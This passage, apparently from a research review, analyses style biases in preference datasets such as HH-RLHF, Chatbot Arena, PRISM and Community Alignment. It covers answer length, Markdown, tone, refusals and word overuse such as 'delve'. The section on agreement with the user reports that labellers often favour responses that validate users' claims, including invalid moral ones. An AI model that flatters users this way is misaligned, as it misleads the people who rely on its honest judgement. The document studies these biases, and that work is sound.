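Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses in the combined HH-RLHF data were only 2.87 words longer on average, and they described the length bias as modest. But the average would also be small if longer answers won in one part of the data and lost in the other. Reporting the difference separately for each part would show whether this happened.

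### Votes on forums and in arenas

Stack Exchange's rate of 59.6% is the clearest figure for user-generated data. It is about four points above WebGPT's but almost the same as Anthropic Helpful's, so these datasets give little reason to think that voters prefer length more than recruited labellers do. Answers posted early have more time to gather votes, so if they tend to be short, the 59.6% may understate how much voters prefer longer answers.

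Published chosen-longer rates for Reddit and Arena votes are hard to find. The closest evidence for Reddit comes from Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, who measured how much information length provides about which answer people preferred. Their measure compares how uncertain a model is about the label with and without access to a feature:

information = H(label) − H(label given the feature)

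If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the chosen one, the uncertainty about which was chosen is one bit. If an analyst learns only which answer is longer, and the longer one is chosen with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The information provided by length is the difference between the two. A chosen-longer rate of 56% gives about 0.01 bits, the level below which Zhang, Behzad and colleagues treat a feature as useless. A rate of 59% gives about 0.024 bits, and RAIL's 34% gives about 0.075.

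They found that length was more informative about the preferred answer in the Stanford Human Preferences data, which come from Reddit, than in Anthropic's helpfulness data. In both datasets, the text contained useful information beyond length. This measure cannot replace a chosen-longer rate because it does not show whether longer or shorter answers were preferred, so rates of 41% and 59% give the same result. The researchers suggest that length differences in preference data could explain why GPT-4 prefers longer texts when it acts as a judge. In the Reddit data, the rule that a chosen comment cannot be the earlier one may also have contributed to the link with length.

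Arena data also have the problem of ties, which a chosen-longer rate has to leave out. *TODO* (2024) reports that 29.4% of the pairs in a published set of Chatbot Arena conversations are ties. If the rate among the remaining votes were 59%, visitors would have chosen the longer answer in about 42% of all comparisons, the shorter in 29%, and neither in 29%. Reporting only the 59% would make length look more decisive than it was. Both the Reddit and the Arena data are public, so an analyst could calculate the missing rates directly.

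### A fault or a taste for content

Some researchers treat a preference for longer answers as a bias to remove, but readers may reasonably want the extra content.

In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) asked three experts to compare pairs of product review summaries, producing 940 preference pairs. The preferred summaries averaged 85 words and the others 67. The researchers' explanation is that the longer summaries contained more details from the reviews. Those details would help a shopper who wants to know whether a laptop cover fits an older model.

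Other measurements fit this explanation. The researchers had a language model, Mistral-7B, score the summaries from 0 to 5 on several qualities. Preferred summaries scored 3.69 for covering the product's features, compared with 2.84 for the others. They also scored higher for conciseness, at 4.05 against 3.44, even though they were longer, but the scoring instructions counted an incomplete summary as a failure of conciseness too.

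Still, this study cannot show that extra detail was why the experts chose as they did. Mistral-7B also wrote the summaries, and the researchers had told it to produce good, slightly bad and very bad versions. For one set of reviews of MacBook covers, the very bad version is two sentences of complaints that ignore everything buyers liked. An expert might prefer the longer summary only because the very bad one is one-sided. The experts were also summarisation researchers, and ordinary shoppers may have less patience for detail.

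*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examines pairwise comparisons of responses to clinical cases and finds that the preferred responses are systematically longer, but not correspondingly better on the qualities that matter most for safety. This suggests that length is a poor guide to safety, though the extra text may still have had other value, such as a clearer explanation.

In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, human evaluators slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length, but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. Either a preference for length or a preference for content could explain the growth, because a larger difference usually leaves room for more information. The researchers suspect that some very long answers contained gibberish. If so, the weakening suggests that evaluators paid at least some attention to the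 content of the extra text.

Labellers may choose longer answers partly because they are more informative and partly because length is an easy shortcut. A labeller might read the first few answers of the day closely, then start judging by length when tired. Both methods would usually lead to the same choice, so nobody could tell from the dataset when the labeller had switched.

### What a length-matched comparison would settle

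In a length-matched comparison, both answers have the same length, so any preference must come from some other difference between them. Suppose labellers compare two equally well-written 75-word summaries of a product, one covering five features and the other covering three. If they choose the fuller summary 80% of the time, they prefer more content, and length cannot explain that preference. If they choose it only half the time, coverage probably does not explain why they prefer longer summaries elsewhere.

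This comparison would settle whether labellers value content when length cannot help them choose, but not whether they also value length for its own sake. To test that, a researcher would have to keep the content fixed and vary the length, for instance by presenting the same five features in 67 words and in 85. Labellers who preferred the 85-word version would be favouring the extra words or their effect on tone and pace.

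Selecting equal-length pairs from an existing dataset is cheaper than writing new ones, but less conclusive because such pairs may be unusual, especially if one model normally writes much more than the other. Singhal and colleagues used a related method to balance their data. They grouped pairs by length difference in bands of 10 tokens, then removed pairs until the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. This brings the share of pairs with a longer chosen response to about 50%, which removes the correlation between length and preference but doesn't show what caused it.

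Length is also hard to change without changing content. Lengthening a legal memo usually means adding an argument or a qualification, and shortening one means cutting something a lawyer may want.

### Differences between the datasets

The chosen-longer rates in the table come from datasets that differ in their prompts, answers and labellers. WebGPT's contractors compared a model's answers to general questions, while Stack Exchange users voted on other people's answers to technical ones. The four-point gap between their rates could reflect the voters' motives, but it could just as well reflect the subject matter or the greater variety of human writing. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3-Preference both have a rate of 56%, although GPT-4 labelled the first and people labelled the second. This does not show that GPT-4 and people favour longer answers equally, because they judged different answers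 to different prompts.

Datasets also differ in how similar the paired answers are. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds that HH-RLHF has many more pairs with very similar answers than UltraFeedback or a set of Arena votes. When two answers say nearly the same thing, labellers have less basis for choosing on content. Some may choose by length instead, moving the rate away from 50%, while others may choose almost at random, moving it towards 50%. Two groups of labellers with the same taste could therefore produce different rates. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effects of prompts, response styles and labelling policies.

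## Formatting and tone: recruited labellers and platform users compared

Informality and hedging are harder to count than length, and an analyst who tests a prepared list of features will miss any that are not on it. Movva and colleagues developed a method that automatically finds differences between paired answers, then tests which of them predict the labellers' choices. They applied the same method to seven datasets, including user votes from Arena and Reddit and recruited labellers' choices from HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

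### From two answers to 32 features

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. They embedded both answers in each pair and subtracted one list from the other:

d = e(A) − e(B)

The subtraction removes much of what the answers share, such as their topic, and leaves a record of how they differ. The individual numbers in d have no readable meaning, though. To find patterns in them, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each d as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a fixed set:

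d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Here v₁ to v₃₂ are features that the network learns from the dataset, and z₁ to z₃₂ are their weights in a particular pair. Training keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero, so about four of the 32 are active in a typical pair. The sign of a weight shows which answer has more of the feature. If v₅ stands for informality, a positive z₅ means that A is more informal, a negative z₅ means that B is, and zero means that they do not differ in informality. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so each dataset has its own list of features. They also tried up to 128 features, but the larger sets contained more duplicates and predicted the labellers' choices no better.

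To describe each feature in plain language, the researchers picked five pairs in which it was especially strong and asked GPT-5 what distinguished the two answers. They repeated this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. GPT-5 mini then read 300 new pairs and judged from each description alone which answer had more of the feature. The researchers kept the description whose judgments correlated best with z, and dropped the feature if the correlation was not statistically significant. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. The correlations averaged only 0.33, so the descriptions are a rough guide to what the features measure.

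Up to this point the method ignores the labels, so the features describe measurable preferences. To find the expressed ones, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·l)

Here l is the difference in word count between the answers, and α is a constant. Because length has its own coefficient, β measures how the feature relates to the choice between answers of equal length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus its chance when the rival has more. A change of +20 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time and loses about 40%.

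### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the regression predicted which answer won. AUC is the probability that the regression gives answer A a better chance in a randomly drawn pair that A won than in a randomly drawn pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the five main datasets, the features reached 0.672, while a reward model that the researchers trained on the full text of the answers reached 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, although only about four were active in each pair.

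The average hides a large difference between datasets. In Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of readable features accounts for most of what a model can predict about the votes. The scores for HH-RLHF were 0.587 and 0.789, so its labellers evidently responded to much that the features miss, possibly including how well a reply suited the message before it. When the researchers added interactions between prompt and response to a regression on the embeddings, its AUC for HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, though the change across all datasets was tiny.

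Some Community Alignment labellers explained why they chose a response. As another check, a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. When the comparison used four randomly chosen inactive features instead, 33.3% matched at least one. Many feature descriptions are therefore broad enough to match by accident, but the gap between the two rates is too large to be chance.

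Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier and simpler method, uses a language model to propose principles that would explain the labellers' choices. When each method produced its ten strongest features for each of five datasets, 43 of the 50 from Movva and colleagues' method significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The earlier method also missed Arena visitors' preference for Markdown formatting, which Movva and colleagues' method found.

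### Structured answers usually win

The table shows some of the features that Movva and colleagues found. The last column gives the share of pairs whose answers differ on that feature.

| Dataset | Labellers | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Users | Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Users | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
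| Arena | Users | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Reddit | Users | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Users | Joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 11% |
| Reddit | Users | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| HH-RLHF | Recruited | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Recruited | Uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Recruited | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
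| PRISM | Recruited | One general answer without lists or steps | +5 | 16% |
| PRISM | Recruited | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Recruited | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Recruited | Optimistic, without criticism | +12 | 10% |

Small effects should be interpreted cautiously, because only 7 of the 22 features described for Arena and 12 of the 25 for Reddit passed the researchers' significance test, compared with 29 of 31 for Community Alignment, their largest dataset.

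Arena visitors and Community Alignment's recruited labellers both favoured structured answers. In Arena, the answer with more Markdown won about 60% of the time. In Community Alignment, an answer in prose beat one with lists only about 26% of the time, although labellers differed widely. Answers without Markdown also lost 13 points in the preference data for Tülu 3, and answers without numbered lists lost 12 in PKU-SafeRLHF.

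The effect may be larger in Community Alignment for reasons other than its labellers liking lists more than Arena's visitors did. One model wrote all four answers to each of its prompts, so these answers probably differed less in quality than answers from two competing chatbots, which would give layout more influence on the choice. The two features are also defined differently, since Arena's includes headings and bold text.

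PRISM is a partial exception, because answers without lists or steps did slightly better there. Arena has a similar feature, answers without lists or multiple options, which gained 6 points in the same votes that favoured Markdown. Both features combine layout with the number of suggestions, so users may like headings and still prefer one good suggestion to several.

HH-RLHF provides no evidence about formatting preferences. None of its 24 described features concerns lists or headings, presumably because the early models whose replies Anthropic's labellers compared seldom used them. The labellers had hardly any chance to express a preference about layout, so a developer who found no preference for lists in HH-RLHF could be wrong to conclude that they were indifferent to it.

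### Tone divides users from recruited labellers

Each dataset has its own features, so to compare tone across datasets, Movva and colleagues chose a common list of 12 features general enough to occur in several of them. They had GPT-5 mini judge which answer in each pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then estimated each feature's effect on the win rate as before, leaving out any dataset where the feature occurred in fewer than 5% of pairs.

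On several of these features, preferences in Reddit and Arena were the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Answers that gave a flippant joke instead of advice were more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF. Arena visitors strongly preferred an informal tone with jokes, exclamations or emojis, while PRISM participants disliked that tone, which was the largest of the 12 effects in PRISM. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed possible harms, but Community Alignment's labellers disfavoured them.

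The Reddit effects are small. In the features learned from Reddit, informal comments won about 53.5% of the time and jokes about 51.5%, while a separate feature for curt, dismissive quips had a win rate 3 points lower. These features alone would push a model trained on Reddit votes slightly towards slang and hardly at all towards one-liners.

Users and recruited labellers agreed more about hedging, which both disliked. Noncommittal framing lost 21 points in Arena, and uncertain or evasive replies lost 14 in HH-RLHF and 10 in PRISM. Reddit users rewarded definitive answers. PRISM's labellers also disliked answers that gave firm opinions instead of staying neutral (−8), so they wanted a model to engage with a controversial question without taking sides. Movva and colleagues warn that HH-RLHF could teach a model to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though its labellers may only have wanted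 help when it was possible.

Refusals are partly a matter of content, but they also have the largest effect in Arena. They won only about a third of the time, and in the clearest cases visitors nearly always chose the other answer, even if it was sexual or otherwise harmful. With HH-RLHF's recruited labellers, by contrast, replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. PRISM's labellers were also recruited, but like Arena's visitors they preferred models to answer. Informative answers of several sentences gained 44 points over refusals and brief acknowledgements, probably because PRISM's prompts were more often controversial than dangerous.

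The refusal feature in Arena also covers more than explicit refusals. It was active in 16% of pairs, but a language model that searched the data for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. By that count, at least 45% of the pairs behind the 31-point figure contained no explicit refusal. These pairs may have included half-hearted answers or answers with long disclaimers.

### Different people judged different answers

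These contrasts may stem from the material each group judged more than from pay or motive. PRISM's collectors encouraged conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to offend. People visit Reddit partly for entertainment, and a joke there comes from another person who may know the forum's humour. An early chatbot's attempt at the same joke could fail because it is badly written. Showing identical pairs to Arena visitors and PRISM participants would separate their tastes from the material they judged, but Movva and colleagues compared existing datasets, in which each group saw different pairs.

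The researchers also selected pairs differently for each dataset. For Reddit, they kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. For PRISM, they used only the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each prompt. Both rules remove close decisions, where style might have mattered less or more than usual, so effect sizes are not strictly comparable across datasets. The Reddit data come from SHP-2, which also includes Stack Exchange answers, and the researchers do not list removing these among their preparation steps.

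Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate people's choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their appendix says they removed pairs marked "subjective", but this is evidently an error for the opposite. They also removed non-English prompts. A preference for Markdown in advice or creative writing may be weaker in coding when one program runs and the other crashes. It could also be stronger if visitors can't tell which program works and judge by presentation.

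GPT-5 mini may have misidentified some of the shared features, and it probably recognises sarcasm in a forum comment less reliably than an emoji. Random mistakes would make a preference look weaker than it is but would not normally reverse its direction. The finding that jokes have opposite effects in Arena and HH-RLHF is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison of their sizes.

The feature descriptions are less reliable. On Reddit, long and detailed explanations or anecdotes gained 29 points and concise, direct advice gained 31, but detailed answers of several sentences lost 10. Taken literally, these results seem contradictory, especially with length held constant. Each feature probably captures something narrower than its short description conveys. Movva and colleagues advise analysts to read examples with high, middling and low values of a feature before relying on its description.

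### The same instruction with different answers

The comparison between PRISM and Community Alignment is closer to a controlled one because both projects recruited their labellers and gave them the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. The main difference was that 21 models wrote PRISM's answers separately, while in Community Alignment one model was asked for diverse values and wrote the answers together.

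The resulting lists of features have little in common. Many of PRISM's 23 features concern whether and how a model engages with a question. For example, answers that gave substantive information about abortion gained 11 points, while those that said only "yes" lost 32. Several other features concern how models talk about themselves. Answers that did not mention being an AI gained 8 points, and those that avoided the phrase "As an AI" gained 5. Labellers could express a view on such phrases because some of the 21 models used them and others didn't.

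Most of Community Alignment's 31 features concern the content of the advice, such as whether an answer emphasises luxury, time management, food, outdoor activities or the environment. A developer would learn little from these features about whether people dislike hearing "As an AI".

The way of generating answers may have created some of the preferences. Answers that mentioned environmental sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, although 75% of its labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that labellers preferred answers that kept to the question. The model had been asked for diverse values and introduced a theme that the user had not raised. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. When another wanted help building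 a first website, the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

Other themes show the same pattern. Answers that did not emphasise community ties gained 20 points, those that did not emphasise technology gained 19, and those that avoided an economic framing gained 14. The largest gain, 36 points, was for practical answers that did not turn the question into an ethical or philosophical one. These results are consistent with a dislike of irrelevant themes rather than of community, technology or economics. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

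Answers in Community Alignment still differed in style, although they came from asking one model for diverse answers. Movva and colleagues describe the dataset's style as relatively consistent, but its most disliked feature was prose in place of lists, which distinguished the answers in 16% of pairs. A large dataset can reveal a strong preference even when style varies little. To judge how much they can learn from a dataset about layout preferences, analysts therefore need both the share of pairs that differ in layout and the effect of that difference on preference.

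Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods probably caused the difference between the two datasets. This explanation is reasonable but untested, and the projects also used different models and recruited different people. Having one model answer PRISM's prompts using both methods would show how much the request for diverse values contributes, without requiring new labels.

### How Arena controls for style

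Arena's own method begins with a short list of countable features. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it while that research group ran Chatbot Arena. The group already estimated each chatbot's strength with the Bradley–Terry formula, and it added four style terms:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b(A) − b(B) + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + g₃s₃ + g₄s₄)

Here b(A) is the strength of the chatbot that wrote answer A. The terms s₁ to s₄ are the differences between the answers in length, lists, headers and bold passages, and g₁ to g₄ are the weights that the regression gives them. Each difference is a proportion:

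s = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then normalised the differences so that the weights were comparable.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
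| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means scaling each difference to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of beating an equally strong chatbot's answer. The same difference in lists gives a chance of less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists was more than three times as large, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. An analyst who counts lists without controlling for length will therefore attribute much of length's effect to lists.

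These weights seem at odds with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown, also with length held constant. By LMSYS's weights, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in all of lists, headers and bold has a chance of winning only about 4 points higher than an answer equally far behind. One likely reason is that LMSYS's regression includes the strength of each chatbot, while Movva and colleagues control only for length. If the better chatbots of the period also used more Markdown, Movva and colleagues' figure for formatting would include some of those chatbots' advantage in content. The embedding-based feature may also reflect how well an answer is organised, which a count of headers does not. Movva and colleagues also used different votes, dropping objective questions and including newer models. Nobody has run both methods on the same votes, so it is unknown how much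 each reason matters.

Even small weights can change a model's place in a close ranking. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Controlling for Markdown alone raised Claude 3 Opus to eighth, and controlling for length alone raised it only to fourteenth. These models are now old, and the weights describe visitors and chatbots in the summer of 2024.

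LMSYS said that its analysis was observational. A chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step will often write a longer and more accurate answer, and the regression will attribute part of the benefit of accuracy to length. The group hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two effects. Arena still hosts the description of the method, with the same four features and the same hope for trials. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, comes with a minimal example that uses only the two chatbots' names and the winner. Anyone who copies it without adding style features will get rankings that don't separate style from substance.

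Other platforms have adopted similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking based on users' votes that also adjusts for loading time, which compar:IA's researchers had suggested might influence votes. In a personal blog post, *chatbot arena analysis*, ascl1u gives a rough idea of how well style alone predicts votes. 11 simple features, such as word count, bullet points and hedging, predicted the winners of about 98,000 Arena comparisons with an AUC of 0.656. That is not far below the 0.716 of Movva and colleagues' reward model, though the two analyses used different selections of votes. Style may help to identify which chatbot wrote an answer, and therefore how good the answer is likely to be, so the result doesn't show that visitors ignored content.

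### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer a response that agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether the claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then counted how often the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one.

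| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Difference (more − less) | Share more agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the published shares, shows that when the two answers differed in agreeableness, HH-RLHF's paid labellers and Arena's users chose the more agreeable one equally often. On this measure, the two recruited groups differ more from each other than HH-RLHF's labellers do from Arena's users. The gap between the published differences for HH-RLHF and Arena comes from ties, which were more common in Arena.

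Many ties are to be expected in Community Alignment because four answers by one model are likely to treat the user's claim in much the same way. But ties only partly explain the dataset's weak preference for agreement, since its labellers showed little such preference even when the answers differed.

Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated valid claims from doubtful ones. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An Arena visitor who describes treating a friend badly and asks for approval may well vote for the chatbot that gives it. As the stakes rose from low to high, the difference grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in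 HH-RLHF.

Some of these categories may be small, since the researchers report any with more than 100 comparisons. A category of about that size would have a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so the true value behind the −2.3 in Community Alignment could easily be zero. The 23.4 in Arena is less likely to be due to chance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the collection protocols explain part of the contrast. Arena visitors vote for the answer they personally like, HH-RLHF's labellers acted as users on a company's behalf, and Community Alignment's labellers may have treated the task as a question about values. They recommend representative groups of labellers and deliberately varied answers, which are the main features of Community Alignment. Three of the researchers, Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, also helped to create that dataset. The explanation is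 plausible, but the datasets also differ in the subject matter of the claims and in the models that wrote the answers.

The grader is reasonably accurate at detecting inappropriate agreement. It matched the majority label from three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, though the researchers had discussed their disagreements before finalizing their labels. Using two other language models as graders showed preferences in the same direction, and Community Alignment's was again the smallest.

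Agreement and a pleasant tone are separate features, since an answer can cheerfully tell someone that they are wrong. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's labellers favoured optimistic answers and disfavoured critical ones, but showed almost no preference for answers that endorse the user's claims.

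## Labeller identity, word choice and taste in format

Arena's visitors and Anthropic's hired labellers have different tastes, but they also judged different answers, so comparing them reveals little about whether a labeller's country, dialect, age or expertise affects the style of the answers they choose. The best-known claim of such an effect is about the word "delve".

### The "delve" conjecture

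In early 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often. In a Guardian newsletter, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Hern (2024) suggested that the chatbot had come to write slightly like the workers who supplied its training examples, because they wrote them in their own vocabulary. According to Hern, AI companies outsource much of their labelling to English-speaking countries with low wages, and Nigerian business English uses "delve" much more than British or American English does.

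Hern gave no word counts for Nigerian English. The only worker he mentioned, Mophat Okinyi, moderated content for ChatGPT in Kenya, which is a different job from writing or ranking answers.

The conjecture changed as it spread. In a blog post that borrows Hern's title, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described labellers voting for the best response, and called this "a pretty solid theory". The two versions involve different stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a base model on example answers, so workers who write "delve" in those answers give the model something to copy directly. Workers who only vote can favour the word only when it already appears in one of the model's answers.

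*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delve" is 18 to 20 times as frequent in ChatGPT's text as in PubMed, a database of medical research, and four to five times as frequent as in arXiv papers. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, still overused "delve", but less, while its use of "underscore" had risen significantly.

Researchers describe that paper's conclusion about the cause in different ways. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek and Ward concluded that preference training was the most likely origin. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical figure that models overuse, describes their results as consistent with a role for RLHF but not as settling the question. This more cautious reading is closer to Juzek and Ward's own, since they wrote in their next paper that conclusive evidence was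 still missing.

### Words that post-training favours

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for favoured words by comparing Llama 3.2-3B Base, one of Meta's open models, with its post-trained version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and had both models continue each abstract from its first half. Each model produced more than two million words. The researchers grouped forms such as "delve" and "delves" together and compared how often the two models used each word.

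"Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the post-trained model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that other researchers had named as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the post-trained model's text. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

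Some words are on the list by accident. "Radar" became about 27 times as frequent because several abstracts discussed radar and only the post-trained model stayed on topic. The base model's rate for "nuanced", 0.6 per million, amounts to only one or two uses in its entire output, so one more use would have made the increase much smaller.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because Meta also trained the Instruct model to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the word overuse, since none of the other steps is known to produce it.

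*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its tests included OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. When asked 200 times to pick a word, the base model never picked "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. DPO reduced its share to 7%, and further reinforcement learning to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, some of which contain the output of a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more than any other word.

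Picking a word is a very different task from writing an abstract, but here the example answers introduced the habit and preference training weakened it. If Llama acquired "nuanced" the same way, the cause would be the people or programs that wrote its example answers, which fits Hern's version of the conjecture better than Willison's.

### An experiment with recruits from the Global South

To test whether people favour texts that contain these words, Juzek and Ward gave each word a score based on its frequency in the post-trained model's text (I) and in the base model's text (B):

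score(word) = (I − B) / (10·B)

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. Each use of "nuanced" adds about 8.3, while a word that became 2% more frequent adds 0.002.

GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. The researchers discarded new abstracts shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any that contained one of 21 words associated with AI, because those words had already provoked a backlash. The excluded words included "delve", which had made the conjecture famous, so the experiment does not test it.

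This left 8,710 versions. For each original abstract, the researchers paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the 30 length-matched pairs with the largest score gaps. The word-rich versions average 105 words and a score of 7.2, and the plain ones average 104 words and a score of 1.7. A single "nuanced" adds more to a score than the word-rich average of 7.2, so in some pairs the gap depends mostly on that word.

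The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They chose countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because technology companies often hire labellers there. About 90% of the recruits came from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. The researchers asked each recruit which version they preferred overall in 20 of the pairs. Excluding unfinished surveys, failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers left 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the word-rich version.

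### Statistical strength of the preference

Juzek and Ward report that this result is highly significant. Their main analysis, a chi-square test, compares the observed choices with the even split expected from coin flips. It gives χ² = 9.4 and p < 0.01, so coin flips would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time.

The test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but they came from only 213 people, who gave about 19 ratings each, and they concern only 30 pairs. Someone who likes ornate prose will tend to choose the word-rich version repeatedly. If the word-rich version in one pair also happens to be clearer, many people will choose it for that reason. Correlated ratings like these contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so the test overstates how certain the result is.

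The researchers also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its intercept, which estimates the share of choices that go to the word-rich version, is reported as 0.524 (z = 33.2, p < 0.001). This z value measures the distance from zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose the word-rich version, so even random choices would have given a z of about 32.

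The intercept should instead be compared with 0.5. The published figures imply a standard error of

0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.0158

and the distance from an even split is then

(0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5 standard errors

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55.5%, so it includes an even split.

The true uncertainty may be greater still. The paper gives the variance between participants as 0.104. With 213 participants, this alone would produce a standard error of about 0.022, larger than the 0.0158 implied by the z value. This may be because the statistical model treated each person's ratings of different pairs as if they came from different people. Either way, the experiment gives only weak evidence that the participants preferred word-rich versions.

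The results for "nuanced" make the preference harder to interpret. When the word-rich version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These percentages imply that about a quarter of the ratings, or roughly eight pairs, involved the word. Its use had risen more than that of any other word, so if labellers' choices caused the rise, people doing a similar task might be expected to like it. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" does with some readers. Labellers who worked before such words became notorious may have felt differently. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and about eight pairs are too few to establish that people dislike the word.

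Juzek and Ward argue that training can entrench preferences too slight to notice. The formulas for preference training allow a rough estimate of the effect. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. The ideal model then multiplies the odds of the word-rich version over the plain one by e^(0.096/β), where β is the penalty strength. If β is 0.1, this factor is about 2.6. A slight preference could therefore make such words noticeably more common, but one round of training at this strength would not explain why "nuanced" became more than 80 times as frequent.

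### Identity, task or exposure to chatbots

All the participants came from the Global South, so the experiment cannot show that people there like these words more than people elsewhere do. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that age, location, dialect or the task itself could explain the participants' preference.

Labellers' age is a plausible explanation for why chatbots overuse certain words. Labellers tend to be young, and almost all of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared. Labellers may have favoured the vocabulary of their generation, and training may have sped up its spread.

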